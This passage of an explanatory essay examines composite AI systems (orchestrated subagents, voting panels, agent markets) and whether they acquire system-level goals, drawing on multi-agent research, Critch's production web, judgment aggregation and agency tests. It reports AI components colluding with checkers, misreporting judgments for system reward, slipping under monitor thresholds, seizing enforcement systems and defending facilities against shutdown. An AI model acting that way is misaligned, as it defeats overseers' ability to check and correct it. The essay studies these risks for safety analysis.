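A few developers have started to train composites. In its announcement of Kimi K2.5, the Chinese company Moonshot says it used reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator to split tasks among up to 100 subagents, without fixing their roles beforehand. *SwarmBench* (2026) calls this kind of system an agent swarm, in which the orchestrator creates each subagent during the task and gives it a role, a model, tools and instructions. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems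 through Orchestration Traces*, considers Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer multi-agent coding systems, but as of May 2026 they had not disclosed whether they train these systems to coordinate.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents frozen. According to Prompting Guide, this avoids instability and the problem of assigning credit, because a correct final answer doesn't mean that every subagent did well. This falls well short of the commenter's single computation graph, since only the orchestrator learns from the results of the whole.

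Even so, Moonshot's orchestrator tended to fall back on working as a single agent, a failure the company calls "serial collapse". Moonshot had to reward parallel work early in training to prevent this.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found a similar collapse in a pair of agents that solved mathematics problems. One agent planned and the other did the reasoning, and both ran on the same model with different prompts. The researchers measured each agent's influence by blocking the model's attention to one message and checking how much the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before joint training, but afterward the reasoning agent contributed much less and often returned blanks or copied the planner. The pair's score on a standard test also fell slightly, from 75.0 to 74.4.

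Zhang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training formula, which divided the credit for a conversation by its number of turns. If a two-turn conversation and a four-turn conversation both end in the right answer, each turn counts for half in the first and a quarter in the second. Training therefore favored short conversations, and the easiest way to shorten one is for an agent to stop contributing. Removing the division helped but did not solve the problem, so they also rewarded steps that influenced later ones.

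The critics can cite both cases as evidence that joint training makes a composite more like a single agent even when nobody intends it. But they predicted that integrated systems would prevail because they perform better. In these two cases, the collapse made the systems slower or less accurate, and the developers changed the training to keep the parts separate.

Other results suggest that dividing work among components often makes little difference. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that if every component runs on the same model, that model can reproduce the whole workflow in a single conversation by switching prompts, provided each step has the same context and tools. Each possible transcript has the same probability either way, and the single conversation often costs less to run. A purchasing system that consists of four prompts to one model is therefore no safer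 than one model playing the four roles in turn, and merging the four creates no goal that the composite lacked. Separation makes a difference when the components run on different models, or when one can't see or do what another can.

Some evidence also supports Shah's view that modular systems come first and integrated ones later. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner and an executor that used the same model and tools. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, splitting the work raised the success rate by 6.8 percentage points on ERPNext, a business platform where tasks often involve linked records. On another platform, ServiceNow, the single agent did slightly better. The benefit of splitting shrank as the model became more capable, which suggests that the split mainly made up for the model's weaknesses. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better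 Workflows* (2026) gives a reason not to generalize too far from such comparisons. Multi-agent systems beat a single agent by a few points at most on the usual tests, but those tests consist of single questions that need no coordination.

The forecast that people would drop out of the process is harder to judge. In the 2025 survey, 68% of deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened. Moonshot advertised up to 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5 and, as Zhang reports, 4,000 for K2.6. But Moonshot's figures describe what its systems can do rather than what companies allow, so they don't show that companies have given up control. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle. However, the teams they interviewed limited their systems' autonomy mainly because the systems were unreliable, and that reason will weaken as the systems improve.

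## The case that a system can be dangerous without a coherent goal

A third group of researchers rejects the idea that a composite system would be less dangerous without a coherent goal. Skeptics and critics usually share that idea, though they disagree about whether composites will acquire coherent goals. The third group argues that danger depends on what a system brings about and whether people can stop it, and that a coherent goal is only one of the things that can make a system reliably harmful. A bank run, for example, can ruin a town even though no depositor wants the bank to fail and the depositors are competing with one another for its cash.

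### Whether incoherent systems defeat themselves

Skeptics can reply that a system whose parts disagree will achieve less, and so do less harm. The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argues that an AI with a consistent wrong goal might seem cooperative until that goal conflicted with people's interests. An AI with no consistent goal would misbehave visibly throughout its development, and he expects the harm to resemble industrial accidents or misinformation. Anthropic presents Hägele and colleagues' study of error incoherence as a development of this idea.

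Sohl-Dickstein concedes that a system could become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. He suggests that effectiveness is roughly a system's total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the system applies coherently. If capability rose from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction fell from 90% to 30%, effectiveness would rise from 9 to 30.

This formula treats the other 70% as wasted effort. If that effort worked against the objective, the more capable system would undo more than it achieved. So the skeptics' reply is much stronger when a system's parts block each other than when they merely waste effort.

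The formula also covers only progress toward the system's own objective. Suppose the negotiator in the purchasing system keeps signing contracts that the checker cancels. The manufacturer gets no steel, but a supplier that hired workers to fill the contracts may go bankrupt. Incoherence should make a system worse at long plans, such as evading shutdown for years, but it doesn't keep the side effects small. People are one of Sohl-Dickstein's main examples of incoherence, and they have driven many species to extinction, mostly without planning to.

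### Processes that survive a change of agents

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2021), describes how side effects that might otherwise point in all directions could add up to a catastrophe. His simplest example of a robust agent-agnostic process is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who is walking in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explains such processes by roles, such as producer and consumer, and by market structure, rather than by what particular firms do.

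Critch's main example is a chain of automated companies that he calls the production web. It begins when technology firms sell software that recommends more profitable decisions, and managers find that it can do most of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in fields like construction, utilities and manufacturing, trade increasingly with each other, until together they need nothing from companies outside the web. One of them builds a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software, and the remaining workers leave with generous severance pay.

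Goods become very cheap, so few people complain. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

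Critch then varies the actors' roles. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and stricter countries give way. Both versions end the same way because competition rewards whichever company, bank or country removes the next delay.

This can happen even when every AI does what its owners ask. Suppose the manufacturer and a rival both let AI run their purchasing, and each board reviews the decisions weekly. With reviews, each company earns $10 million a year. If only one company drops its reviews, it moves faster and earns $12 million, while the other earns $6 million. If both drop them, neither gains an advantage, and uncaught mistakes reduce each company's earnings to $9 million. Whatever its rival does, each company earns more by dropping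 its reviews (12 instead of 10, or 9 instead of 6). Both boards therefore drop them, and both end up with less money and less control than before. They then face the same choice about the next human check.

Replacing one company's AI with a more obedient one would change none of these numbers. An agreement between the boards would change them, but hundreds of companies in many countries would find it harder to agree than two companies would. Critch wants developers to give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside, and governments and companies to reduce the competitive pressure. He considers both valuable and arguably necessary.

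Critch prefers not to call the process an agent. But the production web seems to have a system-level goal, because it keeps increasing production even when the companies, the banks or the order of events change. A critic could therefore cite the story as evidence that competition gives composite systems goals. The story shows that harm can occur without anyone aiming at it, which is weaker than showing that harm can occur without a coherent goal.

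Critch's argument also assumes very effective competition. One reviewer of his post, who calls it one of the most important ever written on AI catastrophe, objects that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against them. Looking after people may also cost too little to make a company uncompetitive. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people, and wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested. When the others' wealth has grown 10,000-fold, this owner's has grown about 6,900-fold. This owner falls behind slowly, whereas the board that kept its reviews lost 40% of its profit at once. Critch's argument depends more on how much of a disadvantage human control is than on whether the companies have goals.

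The end of the story is also harder to explain without agency than the beginning. Managers can hand over their work one task at a time, but by the end the companies' facilities are "well-defended" against people who want to shut them. In *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, Ngo raised this problem about a similar scenario by another safety researcher, Paul Christiano. Ngo argued that if AI systems overcome human resistance through a deliberate plan, they sound like misaligned agents rather than narrow systems that optimize something easy to measure. Christiano replied that he had not meant to distinguish the two, and that it didn't seem to matter much whether the systems pursued the objectives used in training or other values they had picked up. Even if the source of the goal matters less, the scenario still involves planning.

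### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and many coauthors, describes smaller-scale failures. It warns that agents can cause disasters together even if each one faithfully serves its user. It classifies these failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it. In the report's experiment, two language models controlled simulated cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. Without special training, the models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. The researchers then trained one on the American convention of pulling to the right and the other on an Indian convention of pulling to the left, and the pair failed in 31 of 40. This shows that two models can fail together even when each follows a sensible rule.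 Because the researchers built in the mismatch, the failure rate doesn't predict how often real cars would block an emergency vehicle.

The report uses "conflict" broadly, for any case in which agents with different goals reach an outcome that could be better for some of them and no worse for the others. Its example is a 2024 test called GovSim, in which language models shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. If one agent takes too many fish, the others often respond by taking more too, and the lake empties faster. Those models are now old, but according to the report, general progress is unlikely to solve the problem. Better communication should reduce miscoordination, but more capable agents with opposed interests may do each other more damage.

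Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. From 2017, many German gas stations adopted algorithms that set prices using past prices, competitors' prices and the weather. In places with two competing stations, adoption raised profit margins by 28%. The report takes this as strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude, keeping prices high at drivers' expense.

The gas stations are a poor example of incoherence because their algorithms worked together too well. The same could happen inside a composite. If the checker in the purchasing system learns to approve whatever the negotiator proposes, the system becomes more coherent but less safe. Many safety proposals, including Drexler's, rely on some AIs to check others, so these proposals fail if the AIs collude.

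### General intelligence spread across a group

Some of a composite's danger may come from abilities that no component has. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do any task people routinely do. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that AGI may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it. They call this the "patchwork AGI hypothesis".

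Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of AI agents producing a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third writes code to analyze trends, and an orchestrator combines the results. None of them could produce the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect companies to build such groups because the best general model costs too much for most tasks, and because shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire each other. A better orchestrator might suddenly make the whole network much more capable, and people might not notice because developers usually test individual models.

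The hypothesis depends partly on individual models remaining uneven in ability. According to the paper, the longest software tasks most models can complete would take a skilled person under three hours. Newer models have passed that limit, so a single model might become general before any group does, although groups also improve when their models do.

The safeguards that Tomašev and colleagues propose would apply whether or not the group has a goal. Agents would trade in a controlled market with monitored connections to the outside world. An agent would pay a deposit before taking on risky work and lose the deposit if it behaved maliciously or negligently. It would also pay for the costs it imposes on others, for example through a fee for filling a shared database with redundant text. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or halt trading if activity rose suddenly.

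Three more layers of protection would surround the market rules. Each agent would have to meet safety standards, including reliable shutdown, before entering the market. Monitors would look for clusters of agents whose combined abilities were growing quickly, and would keep their thresholds secret so that agents couldn't stay just below them. Outside the market, governments and insurers would assign liability, set premiums and prevent any group from gaining too much power.

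Layers of safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses one dangerous event in ten, and the failures are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. If the same flaw makes every layer miss the same events, one in ten still gets through. That could happen if the agents, the monitors and the AI judges that check their work all run on the same base model.

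Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because people can regulate visible transactions more easily than hidden reasoning. This agrees with Drexler's view that structure can provide safety. But the paper also lists serious obstacles. The agents' market is useful only if it affects the outside world, and every connection that lets it do so could also let harm out. Agents might make more decisions than people can check. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Powerful people or the agents themselves might also take over the central systems that enforce the rules. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which proposes its own institutions for economies of AI agents, takes up the hypothesis and acknowledges that its rules against monopoly don't stop careful agents from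 losing business.

### Whether existing institutions can cope

Price-fixing, overfishing and market crashes predate AI, and societies already have antitrust law, fishing quotas and trading halts to deal with them. A skeptic can therefore accept these examples and conclude that composites need ordinary regulation rather than a new theory of dangerous systems. Tomašev and colleagues point out that corporate law already holds a company liable for what its employees do together. Critch thinks AI developers should learn from organizations with unusually good safety records, and stresses that some agent-agnostic processes protect people. Governments have also started to adapt. For example, Australia's industry department funded a study of the problem, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026).

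The usual reply is that these tools work at human speed and on a human scale. If one person can check 200 transactions a day, checking a system that makes a million a day takes 5,000 people. People may also fail to use the time they have. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes how an automated American missile defense system shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people on board. Its operators had one minute to override it, but they trusted the system. The law also has gaps, because it may be hard to show that simple pricing algorithms intended to collude.

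Speed is a good argument for automatic safeguards, such as the circuit breakers that Tomašev and colleagues propose. But circuit breakers react to sudden changes, and the production web develops gradually. Prices fall as it grows, so a regulator who judges companies by their effect on consumers sees nothing to punish. Governments would have time to act, and a fairly small agreement might be enough because a handful of countries control most of the AI industry. But acting would become more disruptive the longer they waited, because the companies they needed to restrain would supply more of people's food, housing and power.

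## Whether a group can hold a view that no member holds

A court or committee can reach a verdict that most of its members reject, even when every member reasons correctly. Legal scholars and philosophers have studied this puzzle, which is related to system-level goals.

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the checker in its purchasing system with a panel of three models. For each order, the panel judges whether the supplier is certified, whether the price is within limits, and whether to approve. It has to approve if both conditions hold and reject otherwise. On one order, the models judge as follows:

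| | Certified? | Price within limits? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every model follows the company's rule. Model 2, for example, votes to reject because it judges the price too high. But the majority verdicts break the rule, because a majority accepts each condition and a majority still rejects the order. None of the three models holds that combination of views.

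Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to this pattern in courts with several judges, where it became known as the doctrinal paradox. In their example, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that must give reasons for its decisions.

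### Voting on the reasons or on the decision

The company can avoid the contradiction by having the panel vote on only some of the questions. In premise-based voting, the models vote on certification and price, and the system derives the decision from the results. It approves this order, even though two of the three models would reject it. In conclusion-based voting, each model reaches its own decision and the panel votes only on those decisions, so it rejects the order. *Logics for modelling collective attitudes* (2017) describes the difference as whether the group or its members draw the inference.

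Premise-based voting can even produce a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet every condition passes by two votes to one and the group approves it. The purchasing panel could likewise approve an order that all three models would reject if it also had to judge whether the delivery would be on time.

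Which procedure is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that premise-based voting accepts everything that conclusion-based voting accepts. This is because a majority that wants to approve an order must also think the order meets both conditions. Premise-based voting therefore approves more good orders, but also more bad ones.

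Suppose each model judges each condition correctly 80% of the time and all errors are independent. If an order meets both conditions, premise-based voting approves it about 80% of the time and conclusion-based voting about 70%. If the order fails one condition, the rates are 9% and 7%. The difference between the two rates is how often the dilemma occurs, about one in ten good orders here. A company that would much rather lose a good supplier than buy from an uncertified one should have its panel vote on the decision.

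*The doctrinal paradox* (2018) sets up this kind of comparison in general terms, defining each member's competence as the probability of judging a single premise correctly. Real panels may behave differently. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) considered it unclear whether the paradox is a significant concern in practice. Three copies of one model that always made the same mistakes would never face the paradox, because they would never disagree. But they would judge each condition correctly only 80% of the time, compared with about 90% for a majority of three independent models.

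### Why a different voting rule does not help

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Their theorem covers any group of two or more members who judge two separate propositions, P and Q, as well as "both P and Q" and its negation. It assumes that each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts every proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever those judgments imply). No rule for combining the members' judgments then has all of these properties:

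- Collective rationality: the group's judgments are also complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which views.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

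The panel's votes show why. Let P be "the supplier is certified" and Q "the price is within limits". Two models accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both". Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts, so the rule must accept all three propositions or none. If the group accepts all three, it contradicts itself, because P and Q together imply "both". If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "both", which implies P, a proposition it has not accepted.

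Larger odd-sized groups face the same problem. Adding one member who accepts both P and Q and another who rejects both gives one more vote each to P, Q and "not both", so the three totals stay equal. In an even-sized group, half the members might accept "both" while the other half accept "not both". The rule then produces either a contradiction or no answer.

A group therefore has to give up at least one of the properties, and List and Pettit work through the options. It can give up universal domain if its members' views are similar enough for majority voting to work. Majority voting works if the members can be lined up in a single order so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are on one side and those who reject it are on the other. Suppose the panel's models differ only in strictness. The most lenient accepts both conditions, the middle one accepts only certification, and the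 strictest accepts neither. The majority verdicts then match the middle model's judgments, which are consistent.

Giving up anonymity means letting one member decide, either always or only when the votes conflict. Many composites already do this by having an orchestrator make the final decision. Such a composite is as consistent as its orchestrator, and its view comes from the orchestrator.

Premise-based voting gives up systematicity because it treats some questions as prior to others, and the members have to agree on which ones. They can easily agree that certification and price come before the decision to order, but someone who is more confident that an order is a mistake than that its price is too high could sensibly reason backward from the decision to the price.

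A group can also give up completeness by taking a position only when enough members agree. List showed that, for three linked questions, requiring support from more than two-thirds of the members guarantees consistency. On a panel of three, this means unanimity, and the models in the example are not unanimous on any question. List and Pettit warn that a group with this kind of rule would rarely get anything done.

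The remaining option is for the group to tolerate contradictions among its judgments or refuse to draw their implications. List and Pettit doubt that any group would want this, because such judgments could hardly guide action. A composite system can still end up with such judgments without anyone choosing it. One component might log that the supplier is certified, another that the price is fine, and a third that the order is rejected, while no component compares the three entries.

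The company could also avoid the conflict by changing its rules. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, proves that majority voting on yes-or-no questions can never break a set of rules if each rule can be reduced to statements linking at most two questions. "Approve only if the supplier is certified" links two, and so does "approve only if the price is within limits". But "approve whenever both conditions hold" links three, and the panel's majorities broke that rule. If the company allowed the panel to reject orders that meet both conditions, the majority verdicts could never conflict with its rules. Grandi traces voting cycles, like the circular vote on suppliers, to the same kind of rule.

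This fix is easy to find for three questions. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) shows that for long lists of linked questions, even checking whether a contradiction is possible is typically a very hard computation.

Numerical estimates can be inconsistent in a similar way. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its total output. The median estimates are €106,000 and 26 million workers, which imply a total of €2,756 billion. But the median estimate of the total is €2,900 billion, even though each expert's own numbers multiply correctly. A purchasing system that took the median of several models' forecasts for tonnage, price and total cost could likewise set a budget that doesn't equal the forecast tonnage times the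 forecast price.

Dietrich and List extend the impossibility theorem to such cases, under somewhat different conditions. The group could take medians only for output per worker and number of workers, then multiply them to get total output. But Dietrich and List note that in a system as interconnected as an economy or a climate, there may be no clear way to decide which quantities to settle first.

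### When a group counts as an agent

List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014) distinguishes summaries of what people think, such as opinion polls, from the views of organized groups, such as courts and companies. An organized group acts on its views, so they need to be reasonably consistent, while a poll's results don't. List concludes from the theorem that such a group usually can't settle each question by looking only at what its members think about that question. Its view depends on their judgments across many connected questions and on its procedure for combining them. Knowing how each model on the panel would vote on an order may therefore not be enough to predict whether the panel will approve it.

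List counts a group as an agent if it has beliefs about its surroundings, has goals, and can pursue those goals in light of its beliefs. The beliefs and goals can be states of the organization as a whole, whatever its members privately think. The definition doesn't require consciousness, and List accepts that even a thermostat might trivially meet it. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares group agents with AI systems, since both are nonhuman, goal-directed agents that can affect society.

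The argument is stronger when a group has to stay consistent over time. List and Pettit describe a political party that announces tax cuts in January and more defense spending in June. When it considers its other spending in September, it has to respect or revise those commitments.

The same constraint can make the purchasing panel's view depend on its history. Suppose the panel votes on one question a day and may not contradict its record. If it accepts certification on Monday and the price on Tuesday, it has to approve the order on Wednesday, although two of the three models are against it. If it instead votes on the price first and the order second, it accepts the price, rejects the order, and then has to record the supplier as uncertified, although two of the three models think the supplier is certified. The models and their opinions are the same in both cases. If the company later replaced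 all three models, the record would bind the new ones too. In this sense, a group that enforces consistency becomes partly independent of its members.

Moen (2023), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, objects that this account overlooks strategy. Members who care about the outcome may vote dishonestly to control the group, and describing the group as an agent hides this. Under premise-based voting, model 2 could block the order by falsely voting that the supplier is uncertified. Someone who treats the panel as an agent would conclude that it believes the supplier is uncertified and expect it to reject that supplier at any price. But if the supplier lowers its price and the panel votes again, model 2 no longer has a reason to lie, and the panel approves. Predicting this requires looking at the individual models. Moen argued in an earlier paper that treating groups as agents doesn't help explain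 or predict their behavior when they form false beliefs in ways like this, and on this view group agency is at best a useful way of speaking.

Dietrich and List prove that when three or more questions are linked, any voting rule that is consistent and treats members and competing views equally will sometimes reward a member for misreporting their judgment. Whether AI components would misreport depends on how developers train them. A model scored only on the accuracy of its own judgments gains nothing by lying, but one trained on the results of the whole system might, like the forecaster that learned to exaggerate the factory's steel needs.

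Moen's objection is strong for groups whose members have a stake in the outcome and can change their votes freely. It is much weaker for the panel with a binding record. To predict that panel's decisions, an observer would have to know the record and the rule for following it as well as the members, and the record and rule are facts about the group. Under the predictive standard, whether to ascribe goals to a composite or only to its members depends on which description better predicts its behavior, so the answer can differ from one composite to the next.

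Neither side's argument shows that a composite has a goal, since the panel could keep a perfectly consistent record for years without steering events toward any particular outcome. Drexler is right that rational parts needn't form a rational whole. But contradictory decisions cost companies money, so companies have a reason to add a step that removes them. That step can give the composite a view of its own, and might make it behave more like one agent, even if nobody retrains any component.

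### Panels, debates and shared memory

When the models on a panel vote separately, nothing keeps the panel's verdicts consistent. Voting on only one question per case prevents contradictions within a case, but the panel can still reject one supplier and accept another with the same qualifications.

Debate might bring the members' views close enough together for majority voting to be safe. The evidence on whether it does so in groups of language models is mixed. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) uses models as stand-ins for people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. Between 24% and 57% of the human groups reached full agreement, depending on the measure, and the models agreed too readily. The paper also cites earlier findings that groups of models drift toward groupthink and develop biases that no individual agent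 has.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, reports nearly the opposite for political questions. In 1,980 five-agent discussions of 12 topics taken from citizens' assemblies, the models' views spread further apart, whereas discussion brings people's views closer together. The models started with only about a third of the variety of views found in human assemblies. Flechtner also measured whether members who agree about the reasons agree about the policies, and found that this consistency rose slightly after discussion, mostly on the less contested questions.

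The two results are compatible, since a logic puzzle has a right answer that models can converge on and a political question may not. Neither study tested whether the group's own verdicts were consistent with each other. Members could agree about everything and be wrong, or disagree without causing a contradiction among the group's verdicts.

Reducing disagreement can also remove the benefit of discussion. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), discussion made groups of different models more accurate at tasks that included reviewing research papers and detecting hidden malicious behavior by an AI agent, but it didn't help groups of copies of one model. So a company that wants this benefit needs models that reason differently, which are also the most likely to produce the dilemma. Dietrich and List show that when shared evidence can mislead everyone, adding members usually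 can't bring even a varied group's accuracy to 100%.

Shared memory is the feature most likely to give a composite a lasting view, but only if something keeps the memory consistent. If each component just adds its findings to a log, the log can contain contradictions. To prevent this, the system has to compare each new entry with the old ones and either reject it or revise the record. Whoever designs that step also influences which judgments survive, much as the order of voting determined which ones survived on the panel.

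Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, tried a design that doesn't require the members to agree. Agents with different roles share a workspace that lists their ideas and disagreements. Every session ends with one decision, the remaining objections, and the conditions for reopening the question. In 98% of sessions, the agents produced a minority report. In the purchasing system, such a report would alert the head of purchasing to an order that two of the three models opposed.

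On 40 non-routine tasks, this design scored an average of 0.95 points higher than free debate. It did best when each agent had only part of the relevant information, so that the group had to reach a conclusion no member could have reached alone. But over all 45 tasks, a single agent scored 0.60 points higher than the group, which used about 62 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). A company would have to value the record of dissent very highly to use this design for every order.

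There seems to be no published test of the discursive dilemma on groups of language models, though such groups are now common. The closest studies measure agreement, accuracy or the quality of discussion, so it is unclear how often real groups contradict themselves. A test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give a panel of different models many cases, each with two conditions and a decision, and count how often the majority votes contradict each other. They could then add a binding record of past decisions, replace the models one at a time, and see whether the panel keeps to decisions that its new members would have voted against.

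## Testing from outside whether a group acts as one agent

List argues that a group agent needs beliefs and goals, but an outside observer may be unable to check whether a group has them. Jørgensen and colleagues propose a test that needs no access to anyone's beliefs. They build a detailed model of all the members and a simple model that puts one agent in their place. If the simple model still predicts correctly after someone changes the members' circumstances, the group counts as a collective agent.

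### Agents as parts that adapt

The detailed model is a causal game, a diagram of who decides what, what each decision affects and what each decision-maker is trying to achieve. It separates every choice from the rule behind it. For example, the choice to buy from supplier A today might follow from the rule "buy from whichever supplier is more likely to deliver on time." The model also includes rules for how the world behaves, such as how often each supplier delivers on time.

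A part of the system is an agent if its rule is always a best response, meaning that no alternative would give a higher expected value of some utility, whatever the other rules in the system are. If the world changes so that its rule is no longer best, an agent adopts a new one.

The definition builds on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which treats agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice steps toward the square where the cheese probably is. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the opposite way, the mouse would learn to step away from the cheese. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adjust if the pipe were wider.

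As with the theorem on consistent choice, a utility that gives every outcome the same value makes every rule a best response, so even the rock counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its rule differs between at least two sets of circumstances. This excludes the rock, but not a component that changes its rule erratically, because a constant utility permits any change.

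### How an actor and a critic make one agent

To model several parts as one agent, a researcher has to specify how changes in the detailed model of the parts translate into changes in the simple model of the agent. Making a change in the detailed model and then summarizing the result must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the simple model.

Suppose an actor-critic system chooses between two steel suppliers and receives a reward of 1 for an on-time delivery and 0 for a late one. The cheap supplier delivers on time 70% of the time and the expensive one 90%. The critic minimizes its prediction error, so it predicts average rewards of 0.7 and 0.9. The actor maximizes the predicted reward, so it picks the expensive supplier. Then a new road raises the cheap supplier's on-time rate to 95%. The critic raises its prediction for that supplier to 0.95, and the actor switches.

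A single agent that maximized the reward itself would have made the same choices before and after the road opened. For a version with one decision and two possible actions, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the match holds for any change in how the actions affect the outcome or how the outcome affects the reward.

Their proof resolves a puzzle from Kenton and colleagues. Under a standard analysis of incentives, neither part of the pair seems to have a reason to influence deliveries, yet the pair influences them to get more reward. Kenton and colleagues had suggested modeling the pair as one agent but hadn't shown why that was legitimate.

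Opponents of Drexler's view can cite this as a proven case in which dividing labor among parts gives the whole a goal that no part has. But it requires the critic to keep learning. If the company had frozen the critic before the road opened, the actor would have stayed with the expensive supplier, and the pair would no longer have maximized reward.

### Countries as agents

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well one agent can stand in for a whole country. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each citizen likes pollution at home, up to a point, and dislikes total world pollution. Each country votes on its own pollution level, and the votes settle where no citizen gains by voting differently. The researchers then reduced individual citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and recalculated the result.

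In the simple model, each country is one agent with a utility of the same form as a citizen's. Its best pollution level is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

Here Q is the world total, A and B describe the country's taste for its own pollution, and D measures its dislike of the total. If A/B is 10 and D/B is 0.4, the country emits 3 units when the world total is 5, and 3.4 units when the total is 4. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict how changes in the citizens' preferences affect the countries' preferences. They tested it on 500 new examples, against a baseline that always predicted the original pollution levels.

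| Who or what decides | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| One random citizen per country | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their preferences and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Payments between citizens give everyone a reason to report honestly. The model's good predictions here were largely built in, because a sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form that the researchers had chosen for the country's utility. Median voting was a fairer test because it came with no such guarantee, and the model still predicted well.

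The citizens were the same in all three cases, so the decision rule made the difference. A country controlled by a randomly drawn citizen still has choice coherence, because in each draw it follows one person's consistent preferences. But the next draw may put someone else in charge, and a model that must predict a single pollution level can't account for that. A model that predicted the range of possible levels might do better. Similarly, a purchasing system that handed each month's buying to a randomly chosen model could be consistent within every month but hard to predict from one month to the next.

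The simulation tested median voting only in an easy case. Each citizen's satisfaction rises to a single best level of pollution and falls beyond it, and with preferences like these, majority votes can't go in circles as the vote on suppliers A, B and C did. The baseline was also easy to beat. A neural network that predicted pollution directly from the citizens' preferences, without treating countries as agents, might have done equally well. The results therefore show that treating a country as an agent can predict its behavior, but not that agency is the best description of it.

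### When a group cannot be an agent

Skeptics would like to be able to prove that a composite is not an agent. Proposition 16 in Jørgensen and colleagues is a first step. It applies to a valid simple model in which every possible change corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and it has two further conditions:

- Each member's rule stays the same whatever the other rules are.
- The simple model's summary of the information that the group acts on merges no cases that differ in the detailed model.

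In the simple model, a group whose parts never adapt can't adapt either, so it is at most a trivial agent.

Many deployed composites seem to meet the condition on rules, at least between updates, because their models and prompts stay fixed. Kenton and colleagues conclude something similar about single systems. A thermostat isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adjust if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but the thermostat together with its designers is one. A trained model that no longer learns is generally not an agent either, though its training process is. On this view, a purchasing system with fixed components may not be an agent even though the system together with the company that keeps revising its prompts is one.

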